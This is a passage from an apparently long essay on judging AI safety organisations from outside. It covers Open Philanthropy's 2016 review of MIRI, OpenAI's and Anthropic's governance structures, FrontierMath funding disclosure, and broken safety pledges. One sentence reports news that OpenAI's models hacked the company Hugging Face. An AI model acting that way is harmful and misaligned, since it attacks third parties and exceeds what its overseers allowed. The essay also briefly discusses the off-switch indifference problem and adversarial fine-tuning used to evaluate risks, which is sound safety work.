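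Before the reviews began, Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked MIRI to predict the verdicts. Soares (2016) published his answers in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. The table compares them with the outcome. Four of the results concern logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove, such as whether a very distant digit of pi is a 5.

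| Result | What it was for | Outside reviews | Soares's chance of a "good" verdict from outsiders | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | Letting a program check proofs about programs like itself | 1 | 10% | Impressive |
| "Optimal Predictors" (draft) | Estimating answers that are too costly to compute | 2 | 25% | Very mixed |
| "Inductive Coherence" | Probabilities that respect logical relationships | 2 | 20% | Sound but unimpressive |
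| "Asymptotic Convergence" | Probabilities that respect observed patterns | 2 | 8% | Sound but unimpressive |
| Logical induction (confidential) | Doing both at once | None | No forecast | Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it |

The first paper shows why relevance and progress need separate answers. It concerns HOL, a formal logic that computers use to check proofs. Suppose a program installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. Gödel's theorems show that a sufficiently powerful logical system cannot prove its own consistency, so the program cannot fully trust a successor that reasons exactly as it does. The paper gets round this by using levels, so that a program at level 5 can trust one at level 4, which can trust one at level 3, and so on.

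In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, and that the authors had needed less than a year of combined work. The reviewer called the result an important milestone, but noted that nobody had yet tried the method on a real self-updating program.

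Open Philanthropy asked its advisers whether the obstacle was real and, assuming it was, how far the paper had overcome it. One called the paper a meaningful step forward but doubted that practical AI systems would ever meet the obstacle. The other thought it the most impressive MIRI work they knew, but found it "less promising than usual" as safety research because future AI systems would probably not reason mainly by proving theorems. From a single mark out of ten, readers could not have told whether a 5 meant good work on a doubtful problem or poor work on an important one.

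Soares agreed that advanced AI systems would almost certainly not be built on logic. He wrote that the aim was to encourage people who build proof-checking tools to make them suitable for software that changes itself. More generally, MIRI asked how one would design a safe AI with unlimited computing power, and studied whatever it could not solve even then. It did not usually start from an imagined disaster and work backwards.

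That is a reasonable way to choose basic research, and a reviewer who insists on a complete path to the goal would reject much good science. But if researchers cannot describe the path in advance, outsiders need another test. Soares suggested one when he wrote that others could judge MIRI's mathematical intuitions more easily once it had a record of solving problems or failing to. In 2016 he also told potential donors that he had set a goal of having, by 2020, a mathematical theory of an ideal reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about. MIRI had not announced such a theory by the end of 2020.

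#### The verdict and the grant

The advisers generally did not believe that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. This objection is stronger now that the leading AI systems of 2026 all rely on deep learning. Open Philanthropy called its verdict on relevance particularly tentative. Christiano had thought about these questions the longest and was the most optimistic adviser, perhaps because he understood them better. He had also worked with MIRI, which could have made him more sympathetic as well as better informed.

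To judge progress, Open Philanthropy compared the reviewed output with what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. A supervised student would have been substantially more productive. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, or roughly $2.5 million over 18 months at that rate. However, the money also paid for work beyond the five results, and Open Philanthropy had asked for a sample that favoured newer staff.

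Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers, and thought any annual figure from nothing to $1.5 million was defensible. Its reasons for giving anything had little to do with the five results. It thought it might have misjudged the research, and few other groups were working on the problem full-time. MIRI had brought capable people into the field and had been early in explaining how hard it is to give a machine human values. MIRI's staff had also put several times as much effort into the review as charities usually did when GiveWell paid them to take part.

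These reasons partly support Muehlhauser's argument of 2012. By 2016 Open Philanthropy, a critical funder, considered the community around MIRI, including two organisations that MIRI had helped to start, a real achievement. But Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem, so the same outreach may have done harm.

### What MIRI's prediction does to the evidence

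MIRI predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had much more time to discuss the work, and that this would be so whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that is true, the poor reviews say little about the research. Suppose, with invented figures, that an outsider begins with a 50% estimate that MIRI had made substantial progress:

| Assumption about reviewers | Unimpressed if MIRI made progress | Unimpressed if it did not | Estimate after poor reviews | Estimate after praise |
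|---|---|---|---|---|
| They usually recognise progress | 30% | 80% | 27% | 78% |
| They rarely recognise it | 80% | 90% | 47% | 67% |

Under MIRI's assumption, negative reviews barely lower the estimate, but praise is also weaker evidence. An organisation that dismisses its critics as unqualified is inconsistent if it then advertises the same people's compliments.

The prediction deserves some credit because MIRI made it beforehand, whereas an organisation that calls its reviewers unqualified after reading their reviews could be making excuses. But a group that had made no progress would have had just as much reason to make the same prediction, so the fact that it came true is not evidence of progress. It shows that MIRI knew how its work looked to others. Soares's figures implied about 1.2 "good" verdicts from outsiders in seven reviews, and they gave at least one. He was wrong about which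 paper they would like, since he had given the HOL paper only a 10% chance. He also predicted that reviewers of "Asymptotic Convergence" would complain that it didn't use standard simplifications, and one did. This suggests that MIRI understood the objection, though not that it had a good answer.

Yudkowsky explained before the reviews why difficulty might be the wrong measure. He thought that the most useful safety ideas would have very simple cores, and that reviewers who had not struggled with a problem for years would think they could have solved it themselves. He thought a complicated proof was more likely to mean that MIRI was still confused. His example of progress was the problem of designing an AI that is indifferent to whether someone uses its off switch. An early proposal by another researcher, Stuart Armstrong, failed, but people who knew about it at least understood that there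 was a problem to solve. This argument could excuse almost any thin result, but it can be tested, because other researchers should start using a simple idea if it is useful, even if nobody admires the proof.

Dewey's 100 hours were also a fair test of MIRI's claim that reviewers needed more time. He had worked with MIRI before and knew the field, but Open Philanthropy remained unconvinced of the research's value after all his conversations with the staff. In the discussion under MIRI's 2016 fundraising appeal, Soares said the size of the gap between them had surprised him, and he blamed himself for it. He had let the conversation focus on which specific failures the research would prevent, and Dewey's summary halfway through revealed many misunderstandings. One critic replied that this made MIRI look "more like a mystical tradition than a research group", and asked how it would win over the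 wider field if it could not convince Dewey.

The critic had a good point about relevance, but the sample of papers was a poor basis for judging progress. Soares said he and Open Philanthropy had misunderstood each other about what the papers were for. He agreed that two of them were technically easy, and said MIRI had finished the main proof of one in less than a week. MIRI had chosen them because the difficulty of combining their methods led to the later result on logical induction. It had also submitted a paper it expected outsiders to like better, but Open Philanthropy excluded it because it did not meet other criteria for the review. Reviewers and organisations can avoid this problem by agreeing in writing, before anyone reads the papers, whether the sample should represent the organisation's best work, its typical work or its newest staff.

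MIRI's cooperation is modest evidence of commitment. MIRI gave a great deal of staff time to a process it expected to produce unflattering reviews. Its fundraiser that autumn raised $589,248 against a target of $750,000, and the critic suspected that the review had put donors off. But MIRI also stood to gain as much as $3 million from Open Philanthropy, so an organisation that cared mainly about money might have cooperated too.

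### The later grants

The critic also bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next evaluation of MIRI's research would not be more favourable. He lost within about a year, and the winner had him send the money to MIRI. The table shows what Open Philanthropy gave and why.

| Year | Grant | Main reason that Open Philanthropy gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 for one year | Possible value despite strong reservations about the research |
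| 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | A very positive review of logical induction |
| 2019 | About $2.65 million over two years | The combined judgement of a committee |
| 2020 | About $7.7 million over two years, including $1.46 million from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Ben Delo | The combined judgement of the same committee |

The review behind the 2017 grant was by a machine learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy described as outstanding. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research overall, but now saw a stronger case that the work had a real chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made several other grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

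Logical induction was the only result in the 2016 sample that no outsider had reviewed, because MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential. MIRI published it that September. If MIRI had kept it secret, the reviewer who changed Open Philanthropy's mind would never have seen the best evidence in MIRI's favour.

Open Philanthropy's explanations of its grants to MIRI became less useful to outsiders as the grants grew. In 2016 it published a detailed argument that other donors could dispute. For the later grants it referred to its earlier write-ups for the pros and cons, and said a committee of people from the effective altruism community had set the amounts. Outsiders could see how much the committee trusted MIRI but not which facts had persuaded its members. The largest grant came in the same year that MIRI reported the failure of its main research programme, so a large grant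 is poor evidence that the work is going well.

### Checking research that nobody may read

In 2018, MIRI began keeping most of its new research unpublished by default. Soares argued that work that makes AI easier to understand might also help others build dangerous systems sooner, and that researchers would think more freely if they did not have to worry about whether each idea was safe to share. He also said MIRI expected most of its progress to come from its own staff, so it saw less benefit in spending months explaining its work to outsiders.

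Only the first of these reasons is specific to dangerous research. Any laboratory would save time by not explaining its work, especially one with nothing to show. An outsider could take the policy more seriously if MIRI had let a few independent people read the research. Fear of helping the wrong developers is a reason to keep research from the public, but a weaker reason to keep it from a few trustworthy reviewers.

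The pseudonymous reviewer Larks, who published an annual comparison of AI safety charities, had donated to MIRI for years. In the 2018 comparison, Larks praised MIRI's earlier work as groundbreaking but declined to donate that year, citing its lack of disclosure and its already large budget and reserves. Open Philanthropy's committee saw the same nondisclosure policy and recommended giving MIRI more money. Larks asked whether a donor could still check the work, while the committee may have relied on its members' knowledge of the people doing it.

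In 2020 MIRI admitted that its main project had largely failed. Soares was unsure why, and because MIRI had kept the work secret, other researchers could not help him find out and might repeat the same mistakes. The failure does not prove that Larks was right, because published research fails too.

An organisation can let outsiders check some things about secret research without releasing it. A trusted reviewer could assess the work, as Dewey and Christiano did for Open Philanthropy in 2016 with the confidential result. The funder should choose the reviewer, who should be free to publish a negative verdict and should state how many hours the review took and what the organisation withheld. Few people can judge such work, though, and many of them are friends or former colleagues of the researchers.

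Outsiders have to take less on trust if an organisation delays publishing its results rather than withholding them permanently. It might promise to publish each result after three years unless an independent reviewer agrees that the result is still dangerous. Without the reviewer, the organisation could extend the delay whenever a result was embarrassing. It should also publish the number of results it is still withholding, so that outsiders notice if none are ever released.

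A sealed record can prove that a document existed on a certain date. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as a jumble of letters, and two years later he revealed the sentence they spelled. Today a researcher can use a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The common function SHA-256 produces 64 characters, and changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string. The researcher publishes the string now and the file later. Anyone can then run the file through the same function to confirm that nobody has altered it. If the file is short enough to guess, the researcher should add random text first, or a rival could try likely sentences until one matched.

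Sealed records are most useful for forecasts of progress. MIRI, for example, could have sealed its expectations for each secret project in 2018 and opened them in 2020, so that outsiders could compare them with the results. But a dishonest group could seal one forecast of success and another of failure, then open only the one that came true. To prevent this, an organisation should announce how many forecasts it has sealed and open all of them on a fixed date. A sealed record still shows only what the researchers believed and when, so someone has to judge separately whether the project was worth doing.

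### An outside review of OpenAI's safety research

AI companies have begun to invite outside reviews of their safety research before they release a model, when criticism can still change the work. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and retrain. Its researchers had first retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. According to the model card, a technical report released with the models, OpenAI asked the biosecurity group SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR to review the method. The reviewers received a draft of OpenAI's paper on the work and some nonpublic details, and could question the researchers for an hour.

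The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked most urgent. For example, it replaced an outdated virology test. It also explained why it had not followed the other three urgent recommendations, and METR later published its own account of the review. An outsider can learn more from this than from a statement that a company consulted experts, because anyone can dispute the published reasons for rejecting advice.

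However, OpenAI chose the reviewers, and an hour of questions is very little compared with Dewey's 100 hours. The reviewers' task was also narrower than Open Philanthropy's. They judged the quality of the research, specifically whether OpenAI had measured the danger well. OpenAI itself decided whether releasing the models would serve the goal of safe AI.

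## Finding out who controls and funds the organisation

The outside reviewers of gpt-oss could recommend changes, but only someone with power over OpenAI's managers could have stopped them from releasing the model. Even if a safety organisation's staff are sincere, its board may cancel their project, replace their director or sell the company. Funders can also influence the work, usually less visibly, by paying for one kind of research and not another or by asking to see results before publication. Researchers who hope for another grant may avoid questions that would embarrass their funders.

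An outsider can ask five questions, in this order:

1. Who can remove the leaders? The certificate of incorporation and the bylaws, an organisation's basic legal documents, set out who elects the directors, and the directors normally appoint the chief executive.
2. Who can change the mission? The same documents give the vote that a change requires and name anyone else who has to consent.
3. Who on the board is independent? A director who isn't an employee may still be a customer or an investor.
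4. Who pays, and can they see or limit the results? Contracts and grant letters answer this better than donor lists do.
5. Which of these answers are public? An answer in a filed legal document is worth more than the same answer on a website, because the organisation can rewrite a web page without telling anyone.

At many nonprofits the directors elect their own successors, so the answer to the first two questions is the board. When MIRI decided against a larger board in 2012, it therefore kept these powers with a few people. The answers are more complicated at AI companies, which have shareholders as well as a mission.

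### OpenAI from 2015 to the agreement of 2025

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with no shareholders, so its directors had a duty to its charitable purpose rather than to anyone's profit. When it created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it left the nonprofit's board in charge and capped investors' returns, limiting the earliest investors to 100 times their investment. OpenAI also announced that only a minority of directors could own a stake in the subsidiary, and that those directors could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. On paper, the nonprofit's board could remove the chief executive.

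OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees who held valuable equity pressed for his return, and he was chief executive again within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). OpenAI's documents correctly stated who could dismiss Altman, but the directors could not make the dismissal last once the staff and the main investor opposed it. An outsider should therefore also ask whose cooperation the board needs.

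In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the company. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's Attorney General the following April to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI announced in May that the nonprofit would keep control after all. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) complained that the petition "advances serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus.

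The attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted OpenAI's revised restructuring plan in October 2025 in exchange for written commitments. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the first proposal but said it was still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

Anyone can read most of the commitments in the California Attorney General's six-page *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The table lists them alongside the gaps that the coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) found almost a year later.

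| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | What outsiders could not see in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, as long as it keeps its special Class N shares | Whether these powers will survive a stock market listing |
| Mission | The company and the foundation have the same mission; the company needs the foundation's written approval to change it | How OpenAI would carry out its promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival close to building advanced AI |
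| Safety decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests | Which decisions OpenAI counts as "safety and security" decisions |
| Releases | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | The contract that gives the committee its approval right |
| Resources | The company supplies the staff, technology and services that the foundation reasonably needs, without charge | The services agreement, and whether anyone works full-time on overseeing the company |
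| Reporting | The company publishes a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | The first report, which was not yet due |

The rule on safety decisions is the strictest of these commitments. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance the mission against stockholders' interests, but OpenAI's directors must disregard those interests when deciding on safety. The rule's effect therefore depends on who decides what counts as a safety matter. For example, OpenAI might be able to launch a model two weeks before a rival by shortening its final tests. The directors could consider the revenue lost by waiting if they treated this as a scheduling question, but not if they treated it as a safety decision. The coalition asked OpenAI to publish the contract's wording for this reason.

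The memorandum gives the foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors, but it does not use that word for the power to remove them. A reader can check the company's certificate of incorporation to find out whether anyone else can dismiss a director.

#### Has the foundation used its powers?

When OpenAI completed the restructuring, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen argued that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", saying there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Some evidence has appeared since. In May 2026, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally asked for delays to models twice and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said nobody had resisted.

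Kolter gave this testimony under oath, which makes it more reliable than a press release, and it shows that the committee does more than approve whatever it receives. But the public does not know how long the delays lasted or what they cost. A three-day delay to get a missing test result, for example, would not have forced the committee to choose between safety and money. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that it has only asked for things they were willing to give.

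The foundation's board has 11 members, and for most of the first year Kolter was the only one who did not also sit on the company's board. The Delaware Department of Justice gave OpenAI a year to have two such members (*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). OpenAI met this requirement about six weeks early by appointing Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026. A critics' site, *OpenAI Report Card*, called this the bare minimum and suggested it was a public relations move, because it followed news that OpenAI's models had hacked the company Hugging Face. Whatever the reason for the timing, Christiano is a strong choice on expertise. He is a well-known safety researcher who advised Open Philanthropy on its 2016 review of MIRI.

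Nine of the 11 still serve on both boards. If the foundation had to replace the company's directors for neglecting safety, most of the people voting would be judging their own conduct. The memorandum requires yearly training for directors who sit on both boards on their separate duties, which may help an honest director notice a conflict but will not remove it.

It also requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the company's board decide who qualifies. Altman is the only manager on the board, so the company easily passes a narrow test of independence. Not For Private Gain objects that two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website. Both have a commercial relationship to protect, and an outsider should take that into account. It doesn't necessarily make them want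 OpenAI to take more risks, since a dangerous product could hurt their own businesses.

Regulators can see more than the public. Senior people from the company must be available to meet California's Attorney General every quarter, and the foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of mission or control. The Attorney General can hire experts to examine such changes at the foundation's expense. The memorandum has no similar rules for ordinary decisions about which models to release. The Attorney General also relied on information that OpenAI supplied.

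The foundation has $167 billion in assets and could afford its own safety staff. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Critics took this as a sign that the foundation's leaders do not see overseeing the company as its main job. OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. The prospectus should show whether the foundation keeps its Class N powers.

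### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI, but they chose a different structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with no parent charity. It has ordinary shareholders and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it designed as a body of five people with no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trustees hold a special class of stock, Class T, that lets them elect a growing number of directors. Anthropic promised in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees would elect a majority of the board within four years.

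Anthropic's trustees cannot directly dismiss the chief executive. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed this in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no such power in the 2026 prospectus. The trustees would have to appoint enough directors who agreed with them, and those directors would then have to vote for the dismissal. The delay allows time to reconsider a rash decision, but also lets the chief executive gather support.

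After Altman's dismissal, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there, and he told them it could not. His answer would reassure an investor who fears that a board might act against the company's commercial interests, but it should be less comforting to someone who wants the board to have that power. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that she thought a similar dismissal could happen at Anthropic.

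#### Who can overrule the trustees?

Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that stockholders could change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent if "sufficiently large supermajorities" agreed. Its reason was that the Trust was an experiment, which is sensible because few people design such a thing correctly at the first attempt. The required majorities would rise as the Trust gained power, but Anthropic did not publish the figures.

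AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that nobody could assess this arrangement without the percentages. If Amazon and Google held enough voting shares, a few investors might be able to abolish the Trust. They might never need to, because trustees who knew this could avoid provoking them. The post suggested that if Anthropic did not want to release the trust agreement, it could let an auditor read it and publish an opinion. It also argued that Anthropic would have published the terms if they had made it look good. The inference is fair but weak, since companies keep many harmless contracts private out of habit or on legal advice.

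The same critic became more favourable after reading a primary document. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports that the certificate's protections seemed consistent with a real attempt to give the Trust some independence. To change the article on the Trust's stock, Anthropic needed a set level of stockholder approval and at least 75% of the board, which meant four directors on a board of five. Once the Trust had elected three of the five, at least two of the directors it had chosen would have to agree to the change.

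Anthropic's certificate of incorporation states the company's official purpose, and anyone can order a copy from the state of Delaware. One person paid $60 for the 2025 version. Anthropic files no Form 990, so Willison (2026) used copies of the certificate to trace the wording of its purpose from 2021 to 2024. The original purpose was to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Anthropic later changed this phrase to refer to humanity's long-term benefit.

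In October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found no provision in the certificate that let other stockholders overrule the trustees. Any such power must therefore be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time. Companies that sell shares to the public usually have to file their important contracts with the prospectus, so an outsider can look for the agreement there.

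#### The Trust in 2026

Two of the first five trustees, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano, had left by April 2024, and months later the Trust had not replaced either. Anthropic's board chose the original trustees. Existing trustees now choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", according to the company's announcement of a later appointment. Anthropic therefore has a say in who oversees it, though apparently not a veto.

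By early October 2026 the Trust had the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. It had chosen Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The fourth seat was empty. Stockholders had chosen the other three directors, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote in a tie. The Trust's directors could not outvote the others until the Trust filled the empty seat, which it had the power to do.

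Anthropic filed its prospectus later that month and listed its shares in November. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. It also shows that the seven founders hold, through a jointly owned company, 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each continuing founder has one vote on how to use this power. If a simple majority is enough, any four of them can outvote all public investors combined.

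Founder control can help the mission, because a fund that buys Anthropic's shares cannot force the company to release an unsafe model by threatening to replace the board. But each founder holds more than 240 million shares and so has a great deal of money at stake, unlike the trustees. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, the Trust can restrain the founders only while employees are willing to let it. OpenAI's employees overwhelmingly sided with their chief executive in 2023, so Anthropic's might do the same. Before relying on his conclusion, an outsider should check in the prospectus which matters employees vote on and what majority they need.

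Mowshowitz thought the Trust looked like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Hastings, Narasimhan and Liddell have run or helped run large organisations, but none of them became known for AI research. A director can be independent enough to stop a release but not know enough to see that he should. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, which therefore probably depends on Anthropic's staff or outside experts for technical judgements.

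According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under the stock exchange's rules because the Trust controls most board seats, so it does not need a fully independent nominating committee. It has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is also a founder and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The Trust was meant to add independence, but it has allowed Anthropic to have a less independent nominating committee.

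### Epoch AI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Customers and sponsors can influence an organisation without having a vote in it. In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, several hundred very hard problems that professional mathematicians had written to test AI systems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about a quarter of them, when earlier models had solved fewer than 2%. Around the same time, Epoch AI revised its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support for the benchmark, which earlier versions had not mentioned.

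The matter became a public dispute in January 2025, when a contributor to the forum LessWrong complained that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied there that Epoch AI had made a mistake by not being more open. He said it had told some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but not systematically and without naming the company. Its contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership until about the time OpenAI announced o3, and he thought it should have negotiated harder.

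OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on them, and that Epoch AI was keeping a separate set to check results independently. None of this shows that OpenAI cheated, but anyone who read the score in December without knowing about the access would have trusted it more than they should have. The mathematicians complained that, because of the secrecy, they had no chance to refuse to help an AI company improve its models or to ask for more money, as some might have done.

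Epoch AI then published a fuller account of who owned the problems and who could see them, and promised to tell future contributors about funding, access and intended use from the start. It also arranged to withhold the solutions to about 50 problems from OpenAI. Withholding them is a better safeguard than the promise, because Epoch AI can compare a model's score on those problems with its score on the rest. A large gap would suggest that the model had benefited from OpenAI's access.

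The case also shows why a funder list is not enough. Money for commissioned work may not count as a donation, and a confidentiality clause can stop even honest staff from mentioning it. An outsider can still ask whether the organisation has any funder or customer it may not name. Staff can usually say yes without breaking the contract, and a refusal to answer is also informative.

### Money and computing credits from AI companies

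Epoch AI and METR both test models from AI companies, but their funding rules differ. METR says it takes no money from the companies or from employees of the leading ones, while Epoch AI accepts paid work from the companies and has promised to be more open about it. METR's rule removes one reason to please the companies. Epoch AI still has that reason, but disclosure lets readers take that into account, and the money can pay for useful work that no donor wants to fund.

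The computing credits that METR does accept are in effect a gift, since it would otherwise have to pay for the companies' models or run fewer tests. Cash would probably create more dependence, because METR could spend it on salaries. With the funding commitments it raised in 2026, METR could presumably pay for ordinary use of the models itself. But it can get early access to unreleased models only if their developers agree, so a company that disliked its conclusions could hurt it by refusing that access. An evaluator can help readers judge how much it depends on these companies by publishing the value of its credits, whether the companies can delay or edit its findings, and whether any company has ended its access.

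### Anonymous donors

Anonymity makes it harder to find out whether a donor has such an interest. For example, an outsider cannot check whether any of MIRI's three anonymous Ethereum investors owns shares in an AI company or wants MIRI to favour one policy over another.

Donors can have good reasons for staying private. Some hold large amounts of cryptocurrency, and criminals have kidnapped people known to do so because a victim can transfer it in minutes and nobody can reverse the payment. Others fear harassment over an unpopular cause, or don't want to receive many requests for money. In 1958 the US Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership lists, and in 2021 it struck down a Californian rule that made charities report their major donors to the state's Attorney General. Anonymous donors are also less likely to be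 giving to improve their reputation. However, the organisation's leaders usually know who the donor is, so they may still try to please that person.

An organisation can withhold a donor's name and still publish most of what an outsider needs to know. For example, in May 2021 MIRI announced a gift of about $15.6 million from an anonymous donor. It disclosed that the donor let it spend at most $2.5 million of the gift a year until 2024, and the rest from 2025. Readers could not tell whether the donor had asked for anything else.

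For other gifts, an outsider can check Schedule B of the charity's tax return, which lists its largest contributions. Charities must generally show the amounts to anyone who asks. Free databases often leave this schedule out, so an outsider may have to request it from the charity.

A charity could also ask an independent director or its auditor to confirm that no anonymous donor who gave more than a certain amount works for an AI company or owns a significant stake in one. This check matters more for an organisation that evaluates AI companies' products than for one like MIRI, which does not. If an evaluator received a tenth of its income from an anonymous donor who owned shares in a company it tests, readers would have good reason to doubt its favourable reports on that company, even if every number in them was correct.

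## Comparing promises with conduct

An outsider who knows who controls and funds an organisation knows who could make it break its word. To find out whether it has done so, the outsider needs a dated list of its promises. Each entry should record five things:

1. The exact words, with the date and a saved copy of the page.
2. The conditions, such as which systems the promise covers and when it ends.
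3. Who could observe a breach.
4. What happened, and how anyone outside knows.
5. What the organisation said afterwards.

People easily forget to ask who could see that a promise had been broken. Anyone can check whether a company has published a report it promised, but only its staff can see how it divides its computing power. If those staff would lose money by speaking out, their silence is little evidence that the company kept its promise.

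| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The organisation did what it promised, on time | OpenAI had a year to find a second foundation director who was not also on the company's board, and appointed Paul Christiano about six weeks early |
| Broken | The promise fell due and the organisation did not do it | MIRI told readers to expect a series of posts from late August 2012, and a reader was still asking about it in late September |
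| Withdrawn | The organisation cancelled or weakened the promise before it fell due | Anthropic's pledge to pause, described below |
| Uncheckable | Nobody outside could see a breach | OpenAI's verbal promise to Epoch AI not to train models on the FrontierMath problems |

An organisation can avoid breaking any promise by withdrawing each one shortly before it becomes hard to keep, so withdrawn promises deserve as much attention as broken ones.

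### OpenAI's computing pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team for "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Compute is processing power, which comes mostly from expensive specialised chips.

OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", which was a fixed amount. If its computing power grew tenfold over the four years, that amount would equal only 2% of what the company had at the end. The headline *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) leaves out this limit, as do many people who quote the pledge from memory. OpenAI also did not say how fast it would deliver the computing power. According to Quartz, one person complained that the pledge could have meant 20% each year for four years or 5% a year.

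The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into other research. A few days later, Kahn cited about half a dozen unnamed sources who said that OpenAI had never kept the promise. They said the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that the team's budget had never come close to 20%.

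It is hard to tell how damning a later figure is. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1–2%. If OpenAI had delivered the promised 20% evenly over four years, the team would have received about 4% by the time it closed, ten months in. But the summary does not specify what the 1–2% is a share of. If the total had doubled since July 2023, 1–2% of it would equal 2–4% of the original amount, which is close to an even pace. The refused requests are better evidence than the percentage.

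Sam Altman responded that summer by reaffirming a pledge to devote at least 20% of OpenAI's computing resources to safety measures, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. This pledge covers much more work than the earlier promise, although the two sound alike. For example, training ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests is a safety measure, but it may do little to help anyone control a superintelligent system.

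OpenAI probably broke its original promise to the superalignment team. The evidence comes largely from anonymous sources, but Leike, who led the team, criticised the company under his own name. Outsiders cannot check Altman's broader promise unless OpenAI publishes how it divides its computing power and what it counts as safety. OpenAI could have made the original promise checkable by publishing the chip-hours the team received each quarter, with the team's leaders confirming the figure.

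### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they could be and set safeguards for each level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its ability to follow the safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the pause applied to releasing models as well as developing them.

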